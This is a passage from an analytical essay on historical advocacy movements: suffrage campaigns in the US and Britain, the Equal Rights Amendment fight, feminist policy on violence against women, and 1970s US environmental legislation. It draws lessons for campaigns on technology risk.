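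The finding is a useful check on heroic accounts, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Utah adopted women's suffrage early without a large surplus of men. New York's voters rejected it in 1915 and accepted it in 1917, and the balance of the sexes can hardly have changed much in two years. The 29 victories are also limited evidence, because the western states shared other features besides a shortage of women, including weak party loyalties and strong farmers' movements.

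The movement may have mattered more at one stage of lawmaking than at others, which would explain part of the disagreement. King, Dahlin and Cornwall found in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time* that legislators responded to suffragists by taking up the issue. They argue that movements should have less influence later, when the rules are stricter and a vote has real consequences. A follow-up by Cornwall, King and colleagues, *Signals or Mixed Signals*, separated the conditions that helped suffragists organise from those that led legislators to act. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that the follow-up found the movement had no effect in the states where it was mobilised, because conditions there suited organising but not influence.

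McConnaughy complains that most studies leave out what politicians stood to gain. A legislator who votes to enlarge the electorate changes who will decide whether to re-elect him. In her account, suffragists succeeded when they formed coalitions with groups whose support politicians already needed, such as farmers' organisations and labour unions. This account fits California well, and it also explains why a bigger or richer suffrage organisation would not necessarily win more states, since women without votes could not punish politicians at the polls.

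### The British suffragettes

British suffragists spent their first four decades working within the political system. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and MP, presented their petition in 1866 and the next year proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights. He lost by 196 votes to 73. Unmarried women who paid local taxes gained the vote in town elections in 1869. In 1897 the main societies formed the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, which Millicent Fawcett came to lead. That year a suffrage bill won a majority of 71 at its first serious vote in the Commons, but no government would give such a bill enough parliamentary time to become law.

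Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in Manchester in 1903, with the motto "Deeds, not words". In 1905 her daughter Christabel and Annie Kenney, a mill worker, interrupted a Liberal Party meeting to ask about votes for women, got themselves arrested and went to prison rather than pay a fine. The newspapers, which had paid little attention to forty years of petitions, covered the case eagerly. The *Daily Mail* mocked the militants as "suffragettes", and they adopted the name.

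Their tactics grew harsher over the next nine years. They heckled ministers and held huge rallies, then broke windows. From 1909 imprisoned suffragettes went on hunger strike, and the authorities force-fed them. From 1912 WSPU members burned letters in postboxes, set fire to empty houses and planted bombs, one of which damaged a house being built for David Lloyd George, the finance minister. Emily Wilding Davison died in 1913 after stepping in front of the king's horse at the Derby.

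Not every supporter had to take such risks. According to *Suffrage in the 20th Century*, the Pankhursts excused the novelist Violet Hunt from the marches that led to prison because she had an invalid mother to support, so Hunt sold tracts in Kensington instead. They were much less patient with members who questioned their strategy. In 1907 Emmeline and Christabel abolished the union's internal democracy, which drove some members to form a rival league. In 1912 they expelled Frederick and Emmeline Pethick-Lawrence, who had largely financed the union but doubted that more violence was wise.

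Parliament's votes in 1911 and 1912 are the best evidence that the later militancy hurt the cause. In 1911, during a WSPU truce, MPs voted by a majority of 167 for a compromise bill to give some women the vote. In March 1912, weeks after suffragettes had smashed shop windows across central London, the Commons rejected a similar bill by 14 votes. Several MPs gave the window-smashing as their reason. But Irish members also turned against the bill, fearing that a quarrel over women's votes would bring down the government that had promised Ireland self-rule, and a coal strike kept away some Labour MPs who supported it. With a margin of 14, any of these could have decided the vote.

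Fawcett's organisation responded differently to the defeat. It made a pact with the Labour Party, the only party committed to women's suffrage, and raised money for Labour candidates running against anti-suffrage Liberals. By 1914 the organisation had more than 50,000 members.

### Catt's plan and the White House pickets

Alice Paul, an American Quaker, had gone to prison with the suffragettes and brought some of their methods home, though not the violence. In March 1913, the day before Woodrow Wilson became president, she and Lucy Burns led a large suffrage parade through Washington. A mob attacked the marchers and the police failed to protect them, and press coverage was more sympathetic to the cause than it had been for years. Paul soon fell out with NAWSA and formed a separate group, later called the National Woman's Party.

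Paul also borrowed the British policy of blaming whichever party was in power. In 1914 her organisers urged women in nine western states to vote against every Democrat, including those who favoured suffrage. Half of those candidates lost, though the politicians denied that the campaign was responsible. Soon afterwards women's suffrage came back before Congress. Paul's party tried again in 1916, but Wilson carried ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president. If the threat of women's votes achieved anything, it was not because women voted as Paul asked.

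Catt was furious, because she was trying to win over the same Democrats. She had returned as NAWSA's president in 1915 with what she called a "Winning Plan", which most accounts date to 1916, though Mead puts it slightly earlier. Under the plan, women in states where they already voted would press their congressmen for a federal amendment, a few promising states would hold referendums under national direction, and suffragists in the South would ask only for partial voting rights. None of these ideas was new, but nobody had previously made the state campaigns serve the federal one. New York mattered most because it had the most seats in Congress. After losing there in 1915, suffragists raised $100,000 within days and started again, and in 1917 they won by over 100,000 votes.

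From January 1917 Paul's followers stood silently outside the White House with banners, and they stayed after the United States entered the First World War that April. They ridiculed a government that was fighting for democracy abroad while denying it to women at home. Onlookers attacked them. The police began arresting them in June and arrested 218 in all. Those who went on hunger strike in prison were force-fed. The authorities released the prisoners in late November after weeks of bad publicity. NAWSA spent the year on war work as well as suffrage, although Catt had been a pacifist.

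In January 1918 Wilson endorsed the amendment, and the next day the House of Representatives passed it with exactly the two-thirds it needed. The Senate rejected it by two votes that autumn and by one vote in February 1919. Both organisations had campaigned against unsympathetic politicians in the 1918 elections, and over a hundred new supporters entered the House. Congress passed the amendment in June 1919, and it became law in August 1920 after Tennessee ratified it. Ratification there depended on the unexpected vote of Harry Burn, a young legislator whose mother had written to him about the amendment.

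### Did militancy or the war win the vote?

Historians still disagree about whether the militancy of the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) helped win the vote. Martin Pugh argues that constitutional campaigners had already won over a majority of MPs by the time the Pankhursts began their campaign, and that militancy did more harm than good. June Purvis, a biographer of Emmeline Pankhurst, credits the suffragettes with making a neglected question urgent, and thinks that fear of renewed militancy influenced ministers during the war. Sandra Holton puts more weight on the constitutional campaigners' pact with Labour, which by 1914 had given the Liberals an electoral reason to act.

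Some of this disagreement is about different years. The arrests and rallies of 1905 to 1908 drew attention and recruits to the whole movement, including Fawcett's side, while the arson came when the cause already had plenty of attention and needed votes in Parliament. The first phase probably helped and the last probably did not. If so, Extinction Rebellion's strategists had better grounds for copying the suffragettes of 1906 than those of 1913. Researchers can now test in experiments how a radical flank affects support for moderates, but they have no opinion polls from the suffragettes' time.

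The effect of the American pickets is harder to judge. Wilson endorsed the amendment about six weeks after the prisoners' release, which suggests that they had embarrassed him into it. But this was also two months after the victory in New York, which had given him a practical reason to change his mind. The pickets may have made Catt look reasonable by comparison, and she may have given Wilson a way to concede without seeming to give in to the pickets. The amendment failed by a single vote before it passed, so nearly everyone who worked for it can claim to have made the difference.

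Gratitude for women's war work is at most part of the reason they won the vote. Wilson told the Senate in person in 1918 that women had earned the vote through their war work, but the senators still voted the amendment down. In Britain, the WSPU suspended militancy in August 1914 and turned to patriotic campaigning, but Parliament took up electoral reform mainly because many soldiers had lost their right to vote by being away from home. The Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, but only to women over 30 who met a property qualification or whose husbands did. Most of the young women who had worked in the munitions factories still could not vote. French women also did a great deal of war work but did not get the vote until 1944.

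In Britain, the war reopened the question and let politicians who had opposed women's suffrage, such as the former prime minister H. H. Asquith, change their minds without appearing to give in to arsonists. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) explains the terms of the deal by electoral calculation. She argues that in countries where some men could already vote, politicians enfranchised women when competition was close and they expected to gain from women's votes. A strong movement gave them evidence of how those women might vote and help in mobilising them. Conservatives who could not prevent reform tried to limit it to older and richer women. Across 32 countries, the head of state at the time of reform was about equally likely to be from the left, the centre or the right.

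Teele still thinks the movement was essential, because people in power rarely share power unprompted. She notes that countries whose suffragists held rallies and marches tended to enfranchise women earlier than France or Switzerland, where campaigners were more cautious. That is only a correlation, and Turkey gave women the vote without a massive campaign. Britain's last step fits her theory well. The suffragists lobbied through the 1920s without returning to militancy, and Emmeline Pankhurst became a Conservative candidate. In 1928 a Conservative government gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

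### Who paid for the coalition

White American suffragists won some of their support by sacrificing the interests of Black women. In the 1890s NAWSA sought support in the South, where white activists argued that enfranchising white women would help preserve white supremacy. Anthony was uncomfortable with this but went along. She asked her old friend Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had come to Seneca Falls in 1848, to stay away from NAWSA's 1895 convention in Atlanta to avoid offending southern members. At its 1903 convention in New Orleans, NAWSA shut out Black suffragists altogether and approved literacy tests for voters.

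The strategy did not even achieve its own aim. Southern legislators found other ways to stop Black men from voting and rejected women's suffrage whether or not it came with literacy tests. NAWSA gave up the most open racism but continued to tolerate segregation in its ranks, partly because it still hoped for southern votes in Congress. Paul tolerated segregation too. Before the 1913 parade in Washington, its organisers told the journalist Ida B. Wells-Barnett to march with the other Black women at the back. She refused, waited among the spectators and joined the white delegates from Illinois as they marched.

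A movement openly committed to Black women's rights might have lost those one or two votes in the Senate. But the bloc NAWSA was trying to placate mostly opposed the amendment to the end, so the compromises achieved very little for the harm they did. Black suffragists had meanwhile built their own organisations. The National Association of Colored Women, founded in 1896, worked for the vote and against lynching and segregation at the same time, which the white organisations treated as a distraction.

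Many women still could not vote after the Nineteenth Amendment. Across the South, poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept most Black women from voting, as they had kept Black men, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924, and some states kept barring them from voting for decades afterward. Federal law prevented most Asian immigrants from becoming citizens, and so from voting, until reforms between 1943 and 1952.

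In 1921 Addie Hunton of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People led sixty Black women to see Alice Paul and asked Paul's party to fight for the southern women who still could not vote. Paul answered that this was a question of race, not sex. Two years later her party proposed the Equal Rights Amendment.

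## The Equal Rights Amendment and laws on violence against women

Alice Paul's draft of the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) began "Men and women shall have equal rights throughout the United States", and she expected a great deal from it. *Phyllis Schlafly and How Forgetting Women's Struggles for Equality Perpetuates Inequality* (2025) quotes her December 1922 forecast that women would make up half of Congress before 2023. In 2023, women held about 28% of the seats.

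Congress took almost fifty years to approve the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), and some of its most effective early opponents were feminists. Florence Kelley of the National Consumers' League had fought for laws limiting women's working hours and setting their minimum wages. The ERA would have made those laws unconstitutional, so Kelley, other progressives and the labour unions opposed it. The Senate passed the amendment in 1950 and 1953, but with a rider that kept every legal benefit women already had. Supporters thought the rider contradicted the amendment and were relieved when the House did not vote on the amended version. The unions' objections faded after courts began striking down the protective laws under the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

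In March 1972 the Senate passed a new version of the Equal Rights Amendment by 84 votes to 8. It would have barred the federal government and the states from denying anyone equal rights under the law because of sex. Thirty-eight states had to ratify it within seven years, and thirty did so by the end of 1973. Only five more had ratified it when Congress extended the deadline to 30 June 1982. No other state ratified in time, and five of the thirty-five had voted to withdraw their approval.

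### Schlafly's counter-movement

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative writer from Illinois who had previously focused on defence and communism, started a campaign called STOP ERA in 1972. STOP stood for "stop taking our privileges", according to a review essay on Bunk History. She argued that American women were already the most privileged people who had ever lived, because law and custom obliged men to support and protect them. She said the ERA would end a husband's duty to support his wife, send drafted daughters into combat and make taxpayers fund abortions. The Nation's *Why Did the ERA Die?* describes her as tireless and extremely well connected. Many of her followers were homemakers from conservative churches who had never been active in politics. They lobbied legislators in person, and brought home-made bread and jam to those in Illinois.

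The rules for amending the Constitution helped Schlafly. Thirteen states were enough to block the ERA, and in almost every state both chambers of the legislature had to approve it. Her side could win by defeating it in just 13 of the country's 99 legislative chambers, one in each of thirteen states. In Illinois the legislature required a three-fifths majority, so a minority in one chamber could block ratification there.

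### Mansbridge's explanation

Jane Mansbridge's *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986) is the best-known account of the amendment's defeat. Mansbridge, a political scientist who campaigned for the amendment, thinks the real puzzle is why it came so close to passing.

Mansbridge begins her explanation by arguing that the ERA would have changed little in the short run. It applied to governments, not private employers, so it would not have noticeably narrowed the pay gap. By the late 1970s the Supreme Court had also used the Fourteenth Amendment to strike down almost all the laws that Congress had meant the ERA to remove, and the public approved of most of the rest. Mansbridge still considers the defeat a major setback, because the ERA's principle would have guided judges and legislators over the following decades.

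The lack of immediate benefits affected how supporters argued. The ERA's supporters were volunteers who had joined because they believed in equality, and a compromise would have brought them nothing tangible, whereas people campaigning for a pay rise gain something by settling for half of it. When opponents said that the amendment would send drafted women into combat on the same terms as men, most supporters agreed, though Mansbridge thinks the Supreme Court was unlikely to read it that way. Some feminist lawyers also argued that equal rights amendments in state constitutions required those states to pay for medically necessary abortions. Legislators in undecided states therefore heard from both sides that the ERA would change a great deal, and enough of them voted no to prevent ratification.

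In polls, a majority of Americans favoured the amendment throughout the ten years, but they mostly supported equality in the abstract, and support fell in the undecided states where people debated it most. New York shows how shallow the support could be. Its legislature ratified the ERA in 1972, but three years later its voters rejected an equal rights amendment to the state's own constitution.

Mansbridge also attributes the ERA's defeat partly to factors outside the movement. Many state legislators resented the Supreme Court's rulings since 1954, when it ordered an end to school segregation, and did not want to give the justices "new words to play with". The new Right was learning to organise through churches and direct mail. Once conservative women were campaigning against feminists, the ERA no longer looked like a benefit to all women. It became a left-wing cause, as environmental protection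 later did, and a partisan cause could not win approval from three-quarters of the states.

In her American Prospect retrospective, *Mrs. America, ERA, and the Dynamic of Deafness*, Mansbridge focuses on a "dynamic of deafness", in which the commitment that makes people give up their evenings for a cause also leads them to listen mostly to one another, so they lose touch with the people they need to persuade. She considers feminism a best case because it valued every woman's experience and so should have been less prone to this than other movements. She recommends keeping organisations alive between campaigns, with steady funding and real internal debate.

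Mansbridge's account explains well why activists would not compromise, but is less convincing on why they lost. Much the same activists had won thirty states by the end of 1973, and the biggest change after that was the arrival of an organised opposition. Mansbridge thinks they could have won three more states only by admitting that the ERA would do little at first, defending it as a long-term principle, and building networks to press legislators in their own districts. She concedes that even this might have failed, since few legislators were open to persuasion.

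The warning about volunteers applies to technology risk, where everyone would benefit from success but hardly anyone has a personal stake in a particular bill. Large donors pay many of the people who work on it, which may make compromise easier. But most of these workers, like volunteers, joined out of conviction, and paid workers can still talk mainly to colleagues who agree with them.

### A dispute over whether the amendment is law

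In 1992 the states finished ratifying the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, 203 years after James Madison proposed it. Supporters of the ERA took this as a sign that old ratifications do not expire. Marshall (2026), in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*, describes the "three-state strategy" that followed. In 1997, three authors who had worked on the question as law students argued that the ERA's deadline did not bind the states because Congress had put it in the resolution proposing the amendment, not in the amendment itself. If so, the thirty-five ratifications still counted and three more would be enough. Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in 2020.

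Officials and judges have mostly rejected the argument. *The Equal Rights Amendment* (Shimabukuro, 2023) reports that Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2020 that the deadline was valid and had expired. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to order the Archivist, the official who publishes new amendments, to certify the ERA. That April, 51 senators voted to take up a resolution recognising it, nine fewer than needed. According to *One page Background on the Joint Resolution* (Zonta USA, 2026), a petition to force a House vote got 214 of the 218 signatures it needed. President Biden declared in January 2025 that the ERA had met every requirement, but *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment* (Bomboy, 2026) notes that he did not ask the Archivist to certify it. She had refused to do so a month earlier.

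Two recent lawsuits concern draft registration, an issue that badly hurt the amendment in the 1970s. Vikram Valame, who said he had lost an internship because he had not registered, argued that the ERA made the male-only rule illegal. An appeals court ruled against him, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to its docket for *Vikram Valame, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump* (2026). That refusal does not settle the legal question. The group Equal Means Equal sued on behalf of women who had tried to register and failed. A judge dismissed its case in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*, and the group has appealed.

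Opponents such as Jipping (2026), in *Gloria Steinem was right*, hold that the ERA died in 1982. The law professor Stephen Sachs treats its status as seriously disputed. But Sachs (2026), in *The Twelfth Amendment and the ERA*, finds that Congress attached legally effective language to the resolutions proposing several earlier amendments, which seems to favour treating the ERA's ratification deadline as binding. In 2020 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who favoured an equal rights amendment, raised another difficulty for supporters. If they count the three late ratifications, they need a reason to ignore the five states that voted to rescind their ratifications.

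The failed campaign may still have changed the law. In November 1971, when the ERA was still before Congress, the Supreme Court used the constitutional guarantee of equal protection for the first time to strike down a law that discriminated against women. It went further while the states were considering the amendment, and some scholars, including Reva Siegel of Yale, call the result a "de facto ERA". It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused, and in one important case the pending amendment helped hold the Court back. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four justices wanted to judge sex discrimination as strictly as race discrimination. Justice Lewis Powell and two colleagues declined, partly because the states were still considering the ERA. The Court later adopted a weaker test for sex discrimination, and Equal Means Equal is now asking the appeals court for the stricter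 one.

### A study of seventy countries

While the ERA was stalling, feminists were winning laws against rape and domestic violence and services for victims. In the early 1970s, few governments treated a husband's violence as a matter for public policy. Activists opened a refuge for battered women in Chiswick, west London, in 1971, and others soon opened in Europe and North America. By 2005 many governments had laws on domestic violence, though some had done far more than others.

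Htun and Weldon (2012), in *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change*, tried to explain the differences. They studied 70 countries at ten-year intervals from 1975 to 2005 and scored each government from 0 to 10 at each date. A government could earn up to three points for services to victims, such as shelters and rape crisis centres, and up to three for laws on domestic violence, sexual assault and other abuses. It could earn one point each for helping especially vulnerable women, training police and other professionals, educating the public, and having an agency to coordinate the work. A country that passed special laws on rape and domestic violence but did nothing else would score only 2. The score measures how many kinds of action a government took, so a high score does not mean that the police enforced the laws or that violence fell.

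Htun and Weldon checked whether each country had autonomous feminist organisations, meaning ones independent of the state, political parties, unions and other bodies whose main purpose was something else. The women's wing of a ruling party did not count, however many members it had. They judged a feminist movement's strength from scholarly accounts and evidence of its public support and activity.

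In *Feminist Mobilisation and Progressive Policy Change*, Weldon and Htun find that strong autonomous feminist movements were the most important and consistent predictor of policy, ahead of left-wing parties, the number of women legislators and national wealth. Those three might not be enough. Sweden was rich, usually had a social democratic government and had many women in parliament, yet the political scientist Amy Elman found that it did less for battered women than the United States did.

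### From independent groups to treaties and laws

The proposed mechanism starts with agenda-setting. Women who organised inside a party or a union had to fit their demands to its existing priorities, such as wages or the next election, and these rarely included violence in the home. Women in independent groups could call it a political problem and make ending it their main demand. They could also open shelters, which gave officials a working service to fund.

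Feminists then took the issue to international bodies. The 1979 United Nations convention on discrimination against women did not explicitly mention violence against women. In 1993, after years of campaigning, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against it, and in 1994 the Organization of American States adopted a binding treaty at Belém do Pará in Brazil. Weldon and Htun argue that strong domestic movements use agreements like these to put pressure on governments. A government that has signed one has publicly accepted that it ought to act, and local campaigners can hold it to that.

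In Brazil, Maria da Penha Fernandes's husband shot her in 1983 and left her paraplegic. Fifteen years later the courts had still not finished with his case, so she and two advocacy groups complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In 2001 the commission found that Brazil had violated the treaty. Brazilian women's organisations drafted a bill, and in 2006 Congress passed the law that carries her name, which provided for special courts and protective orders. But a treaty is not always necessary. The United States has never ratified the 1979 convention, yet its Congress passed the Violence Against Women Act in 1994.

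### Limits of the correlation

A correlation across countries cannot show that movements caused the policies. The policies may instead have strengthened the movements, since a government that funds shelters also gives activists jobs, offices and a reason to meet. Another factor, such as courts open to new claims, may encourage both movements and laws. Htun and Weldon compared movements with several rival explanations, but statistics can adjust only for what researchers have measured. Historians may also be more likely to describe a movement as strong if it won, in which case the measure of strength would partly reflect the outcome it is meant to explain.

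Governments also copy their neighbours and sign the same treaties, so the seventy countries are not independent cases, and one success can appear many times in the data. The weak result for women legislators may understate their role. If a movement gets women elected and they then pass its bills, their numbers add little to a prediction that already includes the movement, even though their work was necessary.

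The finding may not apply to other feminist causes. In earlier work, Htun and Weldon argued that different policies need different explanations, with left-wing parties mattering more for parental leave, for example, and religious institutions for abortion. The study does support the fairly specific claim that when existing parties and unions neglect a problem, independent organisations are probably worth having even where sympathetic politicians are in power. Because the pattern appears across rich and poor countries, it is stronger evidence than any single campaign could provide.

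### A principle or a shelter

The United States offers the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of demand, because feminists there pursued both at once. While the states were considering whether to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment, Congress banned sex discrimination in lending in 1974 and discrimination against pregnant workers in 1978. In the mid-1970s almost every state still exempted husbands from its rape laws, but by 1993 all of them had made marital rape a crime in at least some circumstances. These campaigns involved many of the same activists and opponents.

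Concrete measures against violence had practical advantages over the ERA. Campaigners could win a shelter in one city or a law in one state and keep it if they lost elsewhere, whereas the ERA could not take effect until 38 states ratified it, and only 35 had done so by the deadline. Legislators could also find out what a shelter cost and whom it helped. Nobody could be sure how judges would apply the ERA, so both sides were free to imagine large effects.

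But this comparison does not isolate the effect of making a concrete demand. The ERA needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, while an ordinary law needs far less support. As an ordinary law, the ERA would have passed easily in 1972. People campaigning on technology risk should therefore consider how much support a demand needs as well as how it is worded. A treaty that every major power must ratify is hard to achieve even if its terms are precise.

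### Do the gains last?

The ERA Coalition, which campaigns for the amendment, argues that rights based on ordinary laws are fragile because courts can narrow them, and that only a constitutional guarantee is firm. Recent reversals give this argument mixed support. Democrats Abroad's *ERA Status* (2025) cites the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade* as a reason to adopt the ERA, but that decision removed a right that had rested on the Constitution for 49 years. Judges had inferred the right from the Constitution's general language, and later judges rejected the inference.

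Explicit wording does not settle how courts will interpret an amendment either. Pennsylvania has had an equal rights amendment in its constitution since 1971. In 1985 the state's highest court held that the amendment did not require the state to fund abortions for poor women. The court overruled that decision in 2024, and *ERA in the News* (2026) reports that a ruling in April 2026 cited the amendment to strike down the funding ban, though the state has appealed. Schlafly's warning about abortion funding therefore had some basis, but a Pennsylvania court struck down the ban only after half a century and a change of judges.

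In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the boldest provision of the Violence Against Women Act, which let victims bring federal civil rights suits against their attackers, but the act's grants for shelters and police training survived. When the act's authorisation lapsed in 2019, Congress kept funding the programmes, and it renewed the act in 2022. Services with budgets, staff and local supporters proved easier to defend than the right to sue.

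Governments elsewhere have also weakened protections. In 2017 Russia reduced a first assault on a family member from a crime to an administrative offence if it caused no serious injury. Turkey was the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, and in 2021 it became the first to leave. Latvia's parliament voted to leave in October 2025, though the president sent the bill back. Most of the convention concerns practical matters such as shelters, prosecution and training, but its opponents have concentrated on its use of the word "gender", which they portray as a threat to the family. They have had some success turning a treaty about services into an argument about principle, much as Schlafly did with the ERA. Turkey's 2012 domestic violence law stayed in force after the withdrawal, but campaigners there can no longer appeal to the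 treaty when the police fail to enforce the law.

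## Environmental law from Silent Spring to the ozone treaty

American environmentalists won most of their main laws in about a decade, while American suffragists needed seventy-two years. When Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962, states and cities were mostly responsible for controlling pollution. By the end of 1973 the federal government had an environmental agency, national limits on air and water pollution and a law to protect endangered species. The movement later helped secure the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the same period many of its leading figures supported population control, and governments pursued that goal by sterilising millions of people, many against their will.

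### From a book to federal law

Carson was a marine biologist and bestselling author who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. *Silent Spring* argued that DDT and other new pesticides accumulated in the food chain, killed birds and fish, and might be harming people. She objected to officials and companies spraying pesticides over huge areas without knowing the effects, but she did not want to ban them all. One manufacturer threatened to sue her publisher, but in 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her. Even so, the government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972, eight years after her death.

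Carson drew on disputes already under way. In 1957 residents of Long Island, New York, had sued to stop federal planes from spraying DDT over their gardens, and lost. In 1966 another group there sued the county's mosquito commission over DDT and won a temporary halt. The next year they founded the Environmental Defense Fund. People in the Hudson Valley fought a power plant planned for Storm King Mountain, and in 1965 a federal court let them sue to protect the scenery, even though they had no money at stake.

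In 1969, an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and the polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. Both accidents drew national attention. The Cuyahoga had burned many times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage, but few people outside Ohio had noticed. By 1969, people were ready to pay attention. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, by then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, cites a Gallup poll on which national problems deserved more government attention. The share of people choosing air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

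Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin thought Congress was lagging behind the public, and in 1969 he proposed a national day of teach-ins. Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, became much larger than he had planned. The usual estimate is 20 million participants, a tenth of the population. Muehlhauser could not easily find the source of that number, but notes that a third of it would still have been enormous. A small central office sent out materials on request, and local people organised about 12,000 events, mostly without help from established conservation groups or large donors.

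The laws came quickly. On 1 January 1970, President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. That December he combined several offices into the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and signed a Clean Air Act that required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about five years. The Senate had passed its version with no votes against. Such unanimity is hard to imagine now, because the parties divided over the environment after 1990. Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 over Nixon's veto, the Endangered Species Act in 1973 and the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976.

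### What the activists added

Professional lobbying cannot explain much of this. Muehlhauser reports that the environmental movement had only two full-time lobbyists in 1969. The twelve leading organisations employed 40 by 1975, after most of the main laws had passed. The organisations deserve even less credit for the passage of NEPA. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill, and the major groups played almost no part in passing it and did not think it very important at first. The final version nearly left out the vague clause on environmental impact statements. Environmentalists did a great deal to make the law matter once they realised that they could use this clause to sue agencies, and the courts read it broadly.

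Activists had more influence on the Clean Air Act. In May 1970 a team working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a report accusing Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading author of pollution laws, of being soft on industry. Muskie hoped to run against Nixon in 1972, and both men wanted credit for cleaning up the air. Muskie's next draft was much stricter. Without Nader's report and the crowds on Earth Day, Congress would probably still have passed a clean air law that year, but with weaker limits on cars.

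The United States would probably have had some national pollution laws by the mid-1970s in any case. People tend to care more about clean air and water once they can afford other necessities, and American income per person grew by about a third in the 1960s. Other rich countries acted at almost the same time without an Earth Day. Sweden set up an environmental agency in 1967, and Japan's parliament passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session in late 1970. This does not show that wealth was enough, however, because Japan also had campaigns by victims of industrial poisoning, such as the people of Minamata, where a chemical company had contaminated the fish with mercury.

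Incomes and visible pollution also do not explain the timing. Incomes rose steadily, while concern about pollution tripled in five years. Smoke had been worse in many cities in the 1940s, before St. Louis and Pittsburgh restricted coal and households switched to gas. Most plausibly, wealth and pollution made voters receptive, while writers, local campaigners and journalists persuaded them to see many separate nuisances as one national problem. If so, the movement probably brought the laws forward by some years and made them stricter, though nobody has measured by how much.

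### Rain on 22 April 1970

Two economists have measured a narrower effect of Earth Day. On Earth Day, students in Albion, Michigan, cleaned up a stretch of the Kalamazoo River, which became a park. Their leader, geology student Walt Pomeroy, went on to a career in conservation. Earth Day may not have caused either outcome. Albion may have held a good event because its people already cared about the river, and Pomeroy might have had the same career anyway.

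Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, get around this problem by using the weather. Rain keeps people at home and spoils outdoor events, but whether it rained in a county on one particular Wednesday should have nothing to do with how green the county already was. Rain therefore works somewhat like a coin toss that gave some places a worse Earth Day than others. In simplified form, they estimate

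y = α + φr + controls + e

where y is an outcome in some later year, r is the rain that fell on 22 April 1970 (usually measured against what is normal for the date), and e is everything left unexplained. The controls include income, education, poverty and region. The number they want is φ, the later difference that goes with each extra unit of rain.

The study first examines attitudes, using a national survey that asked people between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, those living in places with an extra 4 millimetres of rain that day (one standard deviation) were more opposed to spending, by 0.08 standard deviations. In the full sample, which includes older people, the effect disappears once controls are added. This difference makes sense because schools and colleges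 held so many of the events. Rain on most other days that April made no difference.

Counties with a wet Earth Day had slightly more carbon monoxide, which comes largely from local traffic, over the following two decades. An additional 2.5 millimetres of rain, about one standard deviation in this sample, was associated with an increase of 0.115 parts per million. Average levels fell by about 2.8 parts per million over the same period, so the effect is about 4% of the overall improvement, much of which came from cleaner cars. The difference became statistically significant only five years after Earth Day, perhaps because the students who attended had to grow up and start driving first. This result is less certain than the one on attitudes. When Hungerman and Moorthy repeated the analysis with rain on hundreds of other April days, about 8% of those days produced an effect at least as large.

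The health result is the most striking and the hardest to believe. Hungerman and Moorthy find that babies born between 1980 and 1988 were more likely to have congenital abnormalities in counties where Earth Day in 1970 was rainy. About 1% of all babies had a recorded abnormality, and an extra 4 millimetres of rain went with an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point. Yet their best estimate, based on a survey in which just 48 people remembered protesting in 1970, is that this much rain lowered young people's participation by only about a twentieth. It seems unlikely that keeping one participant in twenty at home would raise the rate of birth defects by a tenth, up to eighteen years later. Rain may also have shortened events and reduced local news coverage, which would help explain the size of the effect, but some of it is probably chance or an unnoticed difference between wet and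 dry regions.

The finding about young people's attitudes is good evidence that a single day of mass activity can have a small, lasting effect on those who take part. The method cannot show whether Earth Day helped to pass the Clean Air Act, because a federal law applies equally to all counties, whether or not it rained there.

### The road to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. They were popular because they do not burn or poison people, and they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that this stability was a danger. CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas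 that shields the Earth from most ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light at the surface would cause more skin cancer and crop damage. But in 1974 nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock, which showed that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

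*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the response to the ozone theory by DuPont, which had about half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, helped pay for the research, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes a 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

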